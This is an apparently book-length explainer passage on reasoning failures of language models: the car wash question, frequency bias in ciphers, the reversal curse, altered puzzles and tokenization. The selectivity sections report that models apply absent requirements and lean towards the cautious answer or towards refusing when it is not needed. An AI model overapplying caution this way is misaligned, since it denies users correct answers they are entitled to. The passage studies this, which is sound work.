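Text also contains shortcuts. In a school word problem, for instance, nearly every number matters, so a good rule of thumb is to use them all. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models for this shortcut in a 2024 paper on GSM-Symbolic, a set of modified school problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

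Irrelevant clauses of this sort lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and 17.5 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model.

Critics focused on a different finding in the paper, that scores also fell or fluctuated when only the names and numbers in a problem changed. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that much of this was within the range of chance. A model that gets 90% of such problems right will vary by about 3 points from one set of 100 to the next by chance alone. That is a fair objection to the smaller effects, but it can't explain a fall of 17 points, let alone 65. Another possible objection is that people normally mention a detail for a reason, so a reader might suppose that Oliver is throwing the small kiwis out. It is hard to know how many people would read the problem that way without testing a comparison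 group.

The kiwi problem is now so well known that a new model may have been trained on the answer, so testing the model on it reveals little. More recent evidence comes from research on another question, in which the misleading number is a distance.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

A question much like the repair-shop one from the first section spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The answer is again to drive.

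Within days, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to many models. Each model had to pick "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 42 answered "walk", usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel, which is true but irrelevant. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

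Perplexity's model Sonar correctly answered "drive" on its first try, but its reason was that growing the food a walker burns causes pollution. On all ten repeat tries it gave much the same argument but concluded that one should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it*, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the failing models were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this explanation. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only two times out of ten and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

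Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, said in the same article that the question no longer works as a test because it has been on Reddit and the models have learned it. This was premature, since models still chose walking in 36 of 49 votes in a later, undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*. But she was right about the risk. In another of Opper's polls, Sonar Pro answered correctly and cited a published account of the car wash test as part of its reasoning.

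### The distance sets the answer and the car shifts it

One question, however often someone asks it, can't show why a model answers as it does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore varied the distance. They used seven models whose parameters are public, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so a positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means that the model gives walking about ten times the probability of driving. They computed s at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the trip to the car wash. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nothing prevents a person from walking.

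If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash scores should be negative at every distance, whatever it does about coffee. If the requirement is just one consideration among several, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by some amount δ:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

All seven models followed the second pattern. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. Having to bring the car lowered the score, but the model still rated walking more than 100 times as probable as driving. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. So it gives the right answer for a car wash 2 kilometres away mainly because that is a long walk.

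Only one of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the original problem. Its curve was not flat either. Even for coffee 10 metres away it leaned only slightly towards walking, with a score of 0.9, so a modest downward shift was enough to keep the car wash score below zero. Its answers to the original question look like evidence that it understood the requirement, but they reflect a weaker preference for walking.

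The main evidence for this reading is that the car wash and coffee curves are highly correlated, at 0.80 or more for every model, both here and in two similar scenarios about petrol and a flat tyre. This shows that distance drives the answer even when it should be irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that the shift is constant, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate well. For the smallest model, the gap between the curves was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1 overall. Li and colleagues also forced an immediate answer by placing the word "Final:" straight after the question and measuring which answer came next, so the curves don't show what the models would produce after a chain of thought.

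The first version of the paper also reported that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. That ratio came from replacing phrases in the question and measuring how far the score moved. But changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is extreme, whereas changing a car wash to a coffee is fairly mild. When both replacements were vaguer phrases, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19 for the six models that favoured walking. Li and colleagues now treat the comparison as qualitative only and base their argument on the curves.

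### When a right answer is only caution

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test and gave it to 14 models. The test pairs a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement. A shop might be closed, a sofa might be too heavy to carry, or a petrol station might not repair tyres. On the 142 basic prompts in which a requirement applied, the models averaged 84%. They did worst, at 61.5%, when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. In 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70% to 76% to 84%.

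A model can answer such a prompt correctly, though, either because it has registered that the car needs to come along or because it has learned that "drive" is the safer answer to this type of question. Asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two. In the first case the model will switch to "walk", and in the second it will still answer "drive".

CORE-100 is a set of 100 scenarios built on this idea. Each has an active version, where the requirement applies, and a removed version, where a minimal edit has taken it away. In one of them, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ by 2 words in length at most. Let p_A be the probability that the model picks the cautious option in the active version, and p_R the probability that it picks the same option in the removed version. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

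S = p_A − p_R

A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It would get full marks on an ordinary test of hidden requirements, but its selectivity is 0. Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, seven times per prompt. Half of them are here, along with the people who checked the scenarios (small discrepancies come from rounding):

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
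| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, which puts it first on the ordinary measure. But on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious option in both versions, even though the requirement was absent from one of them, and it ranks fourth of the ten models on selectivity. All ten applied absent requirements more often than they overlooked real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstates how well they did. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 0.92 on ordinary accuracy but 0.81 when its accuracy is averaged over the two versions.

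Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than people. The human figure is optimistic, as they acknowledge, because the same raters also determined which scenarios were included. Five people judged each version, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. This rule guarantees the raters a p_A of at least 0.8 and a p_R of at most 0.2, so they could not have scored below 0.6. Even so, the margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all include the human figure. Establishing whether the best models are really worse than humans here would require a new group of people who had no part in choosing the scenarios. For GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, the gap is too wide for this bias to matter much.

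The original weakness reappears in the 16 scenarios where something has to be at the destination. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 there and at least 0.92 in every other group. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time. Results on these 16 scenarios varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96%, GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout got 28%. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem, but it seems fairer to say that some developers had solved this part of it by July 2026 and others had not. Some of the success may come from training on text about the viral question, though Claude Opus 4.6 was already right ten times out of ten within days of the question spreading, which is early for that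 explanation.

In CORE-100, Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant clause to each active scenario, for example that the couch had a light grey fabric cover. No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.3 percentage points, so not every irrelevant detail misleads the models of 2026. But the couch detail, unlike the one about the kiwis, includes no number to subtract, and irrelevant numbers may still be especially likely to mislead models.

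In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that they are. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that suggest a calculation. Across 12 models, the more figures a request contained, the less often the models pointed out that the task was impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing this out 55% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them.

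### Is the question just unclear?

Many people blamed the viral question itself. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive can usually do either, so a helpful listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the person is asking whether such a short drive is worth the bother. Danilevsky similarly said that if a question is deliberately unclear, it is unsurprising that a model misses what the user wants.

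There is some support for this. Wunderlich had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others surely clicked at random, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result, since 57% of the participants would have had to do so.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues list the scenarios that failed human validation for CORE-100. The list includes the code that their 500-prompt test uses for its car wash question. If the code refers to the same scenario, as seems likely, the most famous example of the problem did not meet their own standard for a clear item. They don't record which version of the scenario failed.

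The paired design makes it possible to exclude doubtful cases. In every CORE-100 scenario, at least four of five raters read the question the same way, and several models still missed half or more of the requirements about where an object has to be. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the opposite error, choosing the cautious option when it isn't called for. Reading a question about a couch as a matter of convenience wouldn't make a model more cautious about a lamp, yet the ten models made this error in 12% to 39% of the cases where it was possible.

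The distance curves fit a misreading of the question about as well as they fit a shortcut, because a model that took the question to be about convenience would also recommend walking at 50 metres and driving at 5 kilometres. The two explanations may be similar, since treating a short distance as a sign that the question is about convenience means relying on a cue that works nearly all the time.

Telling the model where the car is corrects only some of its answers, which suggests that confusion about the car's location isn't the only cause. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and her car was parked in the driveway. The model recommended driving in 6 of 20 tries, up from none.

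### What prompting fixes

Jo had more success when the prompt asked for an answer in four steps (the situation, the task, the action and the result) instead of adding facts. The same model recommended driving in 17 of 20 tries. In all 17, it described the task in terms of getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures the task was about the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, "drive" is a natural continuation.

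The experiment tested one model on one question, and Jo didn't include a control such as the gift card. Some of the 85% success rate could in principle be due to plain caution, although the wording of the task lines suggests that most of the success was real.

Li and colleagues did include the control, and their results are much less encouraging. They tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, and that improvement was small, at 0.04. This is partly because most of the models already identified nearly every requirement, which left little room for improvement. Where a model missed requirements, stating them helped. A clause saying that the couch was too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by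 0.16 compared with the clause about its cover.

The control matters because a prompt can make a model more cautious whether or not the scenario calls for it. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions left its accuracy on the active scenarios almost unchanged, but it chose the cautious option more often when caution was unnecessary, and its selectivity fell by 0.04. On the earlier 500-prompt test, the same instruction had seemed to help, raising the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten tries from 66% to 75%. The most extreme case was a prompt that asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on the active scenarios barely changed, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

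This casts doubt on a more hopeful result from Wu and colleagues, who report that a single instruction to check whether a task is feasible made two models much better at spotting impossible requests. But all of their requests were impossible, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The improvement might therefore reflect better judgement or only a greater tendency to refuse.

They also argue that models have the necessary common sense but that the framing of the question suppresses it. They retested cases where the model had mentioned the problem before going along with the request, and when asked in a neutral way, four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, such cases made up 13% of all responses. In another 41%, the model never mentioned the problem, and the retest provides little evidence about those. Jo's follow-up question, which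 asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, did cover outright failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself nearly every time. That supports the idea of suppressed knowledge, but the question was leading and concerned a single fact.

A prompt that works on its own may stop working inside a longer one. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the four-step instruction alone got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 tries. Inside the long prompt of a real product, a coaching tool for job interviews, the same instruction succeeded in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to other lines in that prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state a conclusion before it has reasoned. The two prompts differ in dozens of lines, so this comparison can't show which ones caused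 the failures, but at least one reply fits Jo's explanation well. It opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting along the way that the car had to be at the car wash.

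## What next-word prediction favours

Rulers and short distances are cues in particular tasks, but language models can use how common a piece of text is as a cue in any task. Pretraining rewards them for doing so, and frequency affects their answers even when a task has a single right answer that doesn't depend on it.

### How a likely sentence beats the right one

Averaged over a text of T tokens, the next-token loss from the first section is

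L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given". Training averages this loss over a huge collection of text, so a kind of text that occurs 100 times as often as another has about 100 times the weight. The model therefore gets far more practice at common tasks. Common answers have an advantage too, and a cipher shows why.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "c" becomes "p", "h" becomes "u" and "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Counting back 13 places from each letter recovers the word. "Changed" becomes "punatrq", which differs from "punagrq" by one letter.

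Suppose a model has to decode a sentence about people whose names were "punagrq" for security reasons. By Bayes' rule,

P(sentence | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | sentence) × P(sentence)

Here P(cipher | sentence) measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded letters, and P(sentence) measures how common such a sentence is. For a perfect decoder, the fit is 1 for "chanted" and 0 for everything else, so it makes no difference how common the sentence is. But a neural network seldom rules anything out completely. Suppose the fit favours "chanted" by 99 to 1, but "changed" is 1,000 times as common in sentences like this. The combined odds are then 1,000 to 99 in favour of "changed", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 91%. If the coded word had been "changed", with the fit favouring it by the same 99 to 1, the combined odds would have been 99,000 to 1 in favour of the right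 answer.

The odds in this example are invented, but GPT-4 does make this mistake. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues took likely sentences and replaced one word in each to make them improbable but still grammatical. When decoding the altered sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original more often than the altered version. The argument requires only that training has made the network's outputs resemble those of a good predictor, not that the network explicitly applies Bayes' rule. A good predictor that can't read the letters reliably should rely on what people usually write.

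### Ciphers, lists and temperatures

McCoy and colleagues used this reasoning to predict where models would fail, then tested five models on 11 tasks: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words.

For the cipher task, the researchers started with sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in unlikely words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. When it had to move each "a" or "the" in front of the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely answers and 2% for unlikely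 ones.

The effect appeared even when the models counted the words in a list. Their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than neighbouring numbers. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy tracked how common the number was more closely than how large it was.

The frequency of the input usually mattered much less, presumably because a network that has learned a method can apply it to unfamiliar words. The exception was a task in which the model had to give the birthdays of public figures. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so it has to have appeared in the training data.

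How often the task itself appears in text strongly affected accuracy. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts in letter-shift ciphers were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts and less than 3% with any of the other 22. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode by counting letters than a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer online. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13. Similarly, GPT-4 was much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

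On rare shifts, GPT-4's wrong answers were often famous sayings. Given a message with a shift of 10 about a university professor, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts this for a system that can't read the code at all, because every sentence then fits the letters about equally well, so the most familiar sentences are the most probable.

These results don't prove that the models were incapable of the tasks, because the researchers mostly asked for an answer without any working. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers considerably, though the model was still more accurate on likely sentences and common shifts. A model that can write and run a short program avoids most of the problem.

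It is also unclear how unusual language models are in this respect. People also find likely sentences easier to read and do better at tasks they have practised. McCoy's group suspect that humans would show smaller differences because they can apply an explicit procedure, but they did not test this. They also concede that any system that models the statistics of text, not only one trained on left-to-right prediction, would probably favour likely sentences.

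The bias can affect just part of an answer. In a test from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is two nonsense words, "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o got the second word right but turned the first into "ranker", an English word that also begins with "ra".

### What reasoning training changed

A chain of thought should help with ciphers, since the model can decode one letter at a time. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It did almost as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had on the most likely ones, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages remained.

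o1 still did better on the common versions of two tasks than on the rare versions, but the gap became clear only when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. Its earlier scores were too close to perfect to show a difference. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden sentences were less likely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

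OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought, but it disclosed its length. The model tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely, and far more for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. One possible reason for the remaining bias is that a chain of thought is also predicted text, so each step can be biased in the same way. Another is that training may favour chains that end in a plausible-looking answer. The hidden text would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

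Models may fail at rare tasks partly because they don't retrieve the right procedure unless something prompts it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions automatically. On ciphers, these instructions improved accuracy most at the less common shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do at the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. Those models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't establish how much of the bias remains in the models of late 2026.

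### Facts that run one way

Next-token training favours common text, and what a model learns also depends on the order in which a fact is stated. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer when someone asks who or what B is.

The researchers invented facts about fictional people, so that no model could have seen them before. One was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order, and trained GPT-3 on them. When the name had come first in training, the largest version gave the right description for 50% of the names, but the right name for 0% of the descriptions. When the description had come first, it gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the right description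 for 0.1% of the names. When a model trained with the name first was given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a name picked at random from the same set.

Larger models and models trained with different settings did no better. Training on other facts stated in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, didn't help either.

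The loss explains why this can happen. For the sentence about Barrington, the sum includes a term for the probability of the film's title given her name, but none for the probability of her name given the title, because the name comes first. A very simple language model could store two lists of numbers for each token, u for when the token is the context and v for when it is a candidate for the next token. The score for y following x is u_x · v_y, the sum of the products of matching numbers. Training on "A B" changes u_A and the v lists so that B scores higher after A. To answer the reverse question, the model needs a high value of u_B · v_A. But the gradient for u_B is zero, because B was never the context, and v_A changes only because A was one of the wrong candidates.

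A transformer shares many more parameters between the two directions, so learning to predict B from A could in principle teach it to predict A from B. It would be sensible for a single update to do both. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen because the gradient is "myopic", meaning that it depends on how to predict B from A now and not on any later need to predict A from B.

When the fact was in the prompt, the same GPT-3 models, at every size, reversed it 97% to 100% of the time after three demonstrations. Attention can copy the name from the prompt, whereas a fact learned in training has to be retrieved from the weights using only the description in the question. The reversal curse is therefore a limit on how models store facts, not a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

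In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name him when asked who her son was. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time. For the parents it had named, it identified the child 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 had seen in which order. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals, though Llama models without such post-training showed the same imbalance.

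The internet states many facts both ways round, but Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens will include many facts in only one order, because a few facts are extremely common while most are rare. They therefore train models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names and titles kept whole. The Barrington sentence would become "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington", so the model has to predict her name from the title. With the same total computation, models trained this way were far better at reversal than ordinary ones.

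Other remedies change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. On a reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A modified form of further training then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, which sometimes means predicting a name from the description after it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) keeps next-token prediction and adds to the training data instead.

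A model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two of the objectives that involve hidden words. Models could reverse a fact only when training had explicitly required them to predict the name. Evidence from inside the networks suggested that they stored the two directions separately, with little sign of a shared representation. If that holds more widely, these remedies work by teaching the fact once in each direction, and a model will still lack the reverse of anything it has learned in only one.

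### Famous puzzles made trivial

A well-known puzzle has a well-known answer, so a small edit to the puzzle can make the likely answer differ from the right one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles as little as possible to make each answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the counts would have to reach zero, which would make the difference between them zero. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of them can reach zero in steps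 of 3. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one and the whole island turns maroon.

All ten models did better on the hard puzzles than on the trivial ones. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles to test whether the familiar wording was responsible. They kept the logic but changed the setting, so the chameleons became football fans who change allegiance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six models.

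| | Original (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (64) | Reworded unpuzzle (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

The reasoning models did better than most of the others, and o3 did best. On the 64 puzzles with simple answers, it scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the unpuzzles.

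Malek's group attribute the failures largely to memorisation. Annotators found material carried over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. Twenty-two of o1's solutions were wrong and nearly identical to the solution for the original. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but its solution adapted the argument about differences and omitted that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

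Every model improved when the wording changed, which supports this explanation, but the improvement was often small. Even with football fans in place of chameleons, o1 missed 41% of questions that were supposed to be obvious. Perhaps the new versions still resembled the originals too closely, or some of them were harder than the researchers intended.

Another possible explanation is that the model treats the change as a typing mistake. Someone who types a famous puzzle with one number changed probably meant to type the original. This is Bayes' rule again, but with the error in the user's typing rather than the model's reading. The reworded puzzles can't rule this out, because changing the story removes both the memorised text and the reason to suspect a mistake. There is some evidence against it, since some of the copied solutions didn't mention the change, as a helpful reply to a suspected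 mistake would.

Newer models still make such mistakes when they answer without a chain of thought. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote altered versions of 30 riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, even though any answer that logically resolved the question counted as correct. The 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions.

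The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that remembering the original causes the failures on altered riddles, but a model would also need to know the original to suspect that the change was a mistake. Memorisation also complicates the comparison with people, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered answer to mislead them.

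Fascendini's group consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly everything that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models fail to check whether the question at hand needs a trick. Both points seem right. Expecting a trick lowers the loss on ordinary text, just as expecting a ruler beside a malignant mole did, but it leads to errors when a question breaks the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick.

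Asking for more careful work helps only partly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, all from May 2025 or earlier, on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Structured prompts reliably improved the results, but scores stayed below the near-perfect ones on the original puzzles. None of these three studies tested a 2026 reasoning model with its chain of thought switched on, so o3's result is the best available indication of how far reasoning can remove the problem.

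## Letters, numbers and step-by-step calculation

Some failures result from the form in which a language model receives text. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model receives these instead of letters, so it has to learn in other ways any information that the tokens hide.

### Three pieces of a strawberry

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, a compression method from the 1990s that Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted to language in 2015. The method starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a text, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats. If the text contains "berry" six times, "her" four times, "ferry" three times and "dry" twice, the first merge joins "e" and "r", which appear side by side 13 times.

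| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 13 | er |
| 2 | r + y | 11 | ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 9 | erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 6 | berry |

After four merges, "berry" is a single token, while "ferry" is still two, "f" and "erry". Common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces, which shortens the token sequence, so it takes less computation to process.

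OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which GPT-4o uses, has about 200,000 tokens. It splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the network receives their code numbers, 302, 1618 and 19772. If a space comes before the word, as it usually does in a sentence, the whole word is one token. Either way, the input doesn't show how many r's the word contains.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes a mismatch between language models, which assign probabilities to strings of tokens, and their users, who think in characters. For example, a prompt that ends in a space can produce a worse continuation than the same prompt without the space, because in training the space was nearly always part of the next token.

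A model can still learn to spell, because some text shows which letters a token contains. Dictionaries and spelling lessons list letters, people spell out their names, and typing mistakes make the tokenizer split familiar words in unfamiliar ways. But these clues are scattered, since writers assume the reader can see the letters.

### When networks learn to spell

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) measured how long this learning takes. They invented vocabularies of random "words" of four, six or eight letters, made each word a single token, and trained small transformers on 19 editing tasks. Seven tasks, such as reversing the order of the words, involved whole words. The other 12, such as removing every "r", required knowing the letters in each word. The networks never saw a list of spellings, so they had to work them out from the examples.

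The networks learned the letter tasks late and rather suddenly. With 8,192 four-letter words, a network with 10 million parameters had made no real progress after 750,000 training steps. One with 45 million parameters began to succeed at 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million at 81,000. Doubling the vocabulary delayed the two larger networks to 260,000 and 110,000 steps. Cosma's group counted a network as succeeding once 0.5% of its answers were exactly right, so these figures mark only the start of the skill.

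The paper explains the timing with a theory from the physics of networks. In this theory, a line connects a word to a letter once the model has learned that the word contains that letter. At first the lines form small separate clusters, but at a certain density most of the clusters join up. According to the theory, the general skill appears at about that point. The number of lines required grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the word length. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by about 1.41, and the ratios from the figures above are 1.44 and 1.36.

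Cosma and colleagues also argue in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. They claim that a word's context reveals almost nothing about its spelling. This can't be right as stated, because if each word has a single, unique spelling, a context that helps to predict the word helps just as much to predict its letters. The experiments support the simpler claim that ordinary text rarely links a token to its letters.

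With a small added module that gave each token access to its letters, the 10-million-parameter network first succeeded earlier, at 77,000 steps. On Wikipedia sentences split by the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the network without the module never learned the letters. These networks are thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, so the results are better evidence for the order in which skills appear than for what a large model lacks. *StochasTok* reports a simpler remedy that leaves the network unchanged. During pretraining, the tokenizer splits the same text in different ways, so the model learns that "berry" and its smaller pieces are interchangeable.

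### Counting the letters

To answer the strawberry question, a model has to count the letters as well as know them. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes an ordinary language model that was asked to work step by step. It correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, and then answered that there are two r's. The letters were in the model's input when it answered, so the split into tokens can't have hidden them. Perhaps the model had learned the wrong answer from text, or just counted badly.

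*CharBench* (2025) tested this more systematically by asking a range of models to count letters and to find the letter at a given position. The average accuracy was 50.3%. The way the tokenizer split a word mattered little, and other properties, such as the word's length, predicted failure better. This doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, because the models received every word as tokens. The study could only compare one split with another, and a model that read single letters might have done much better.

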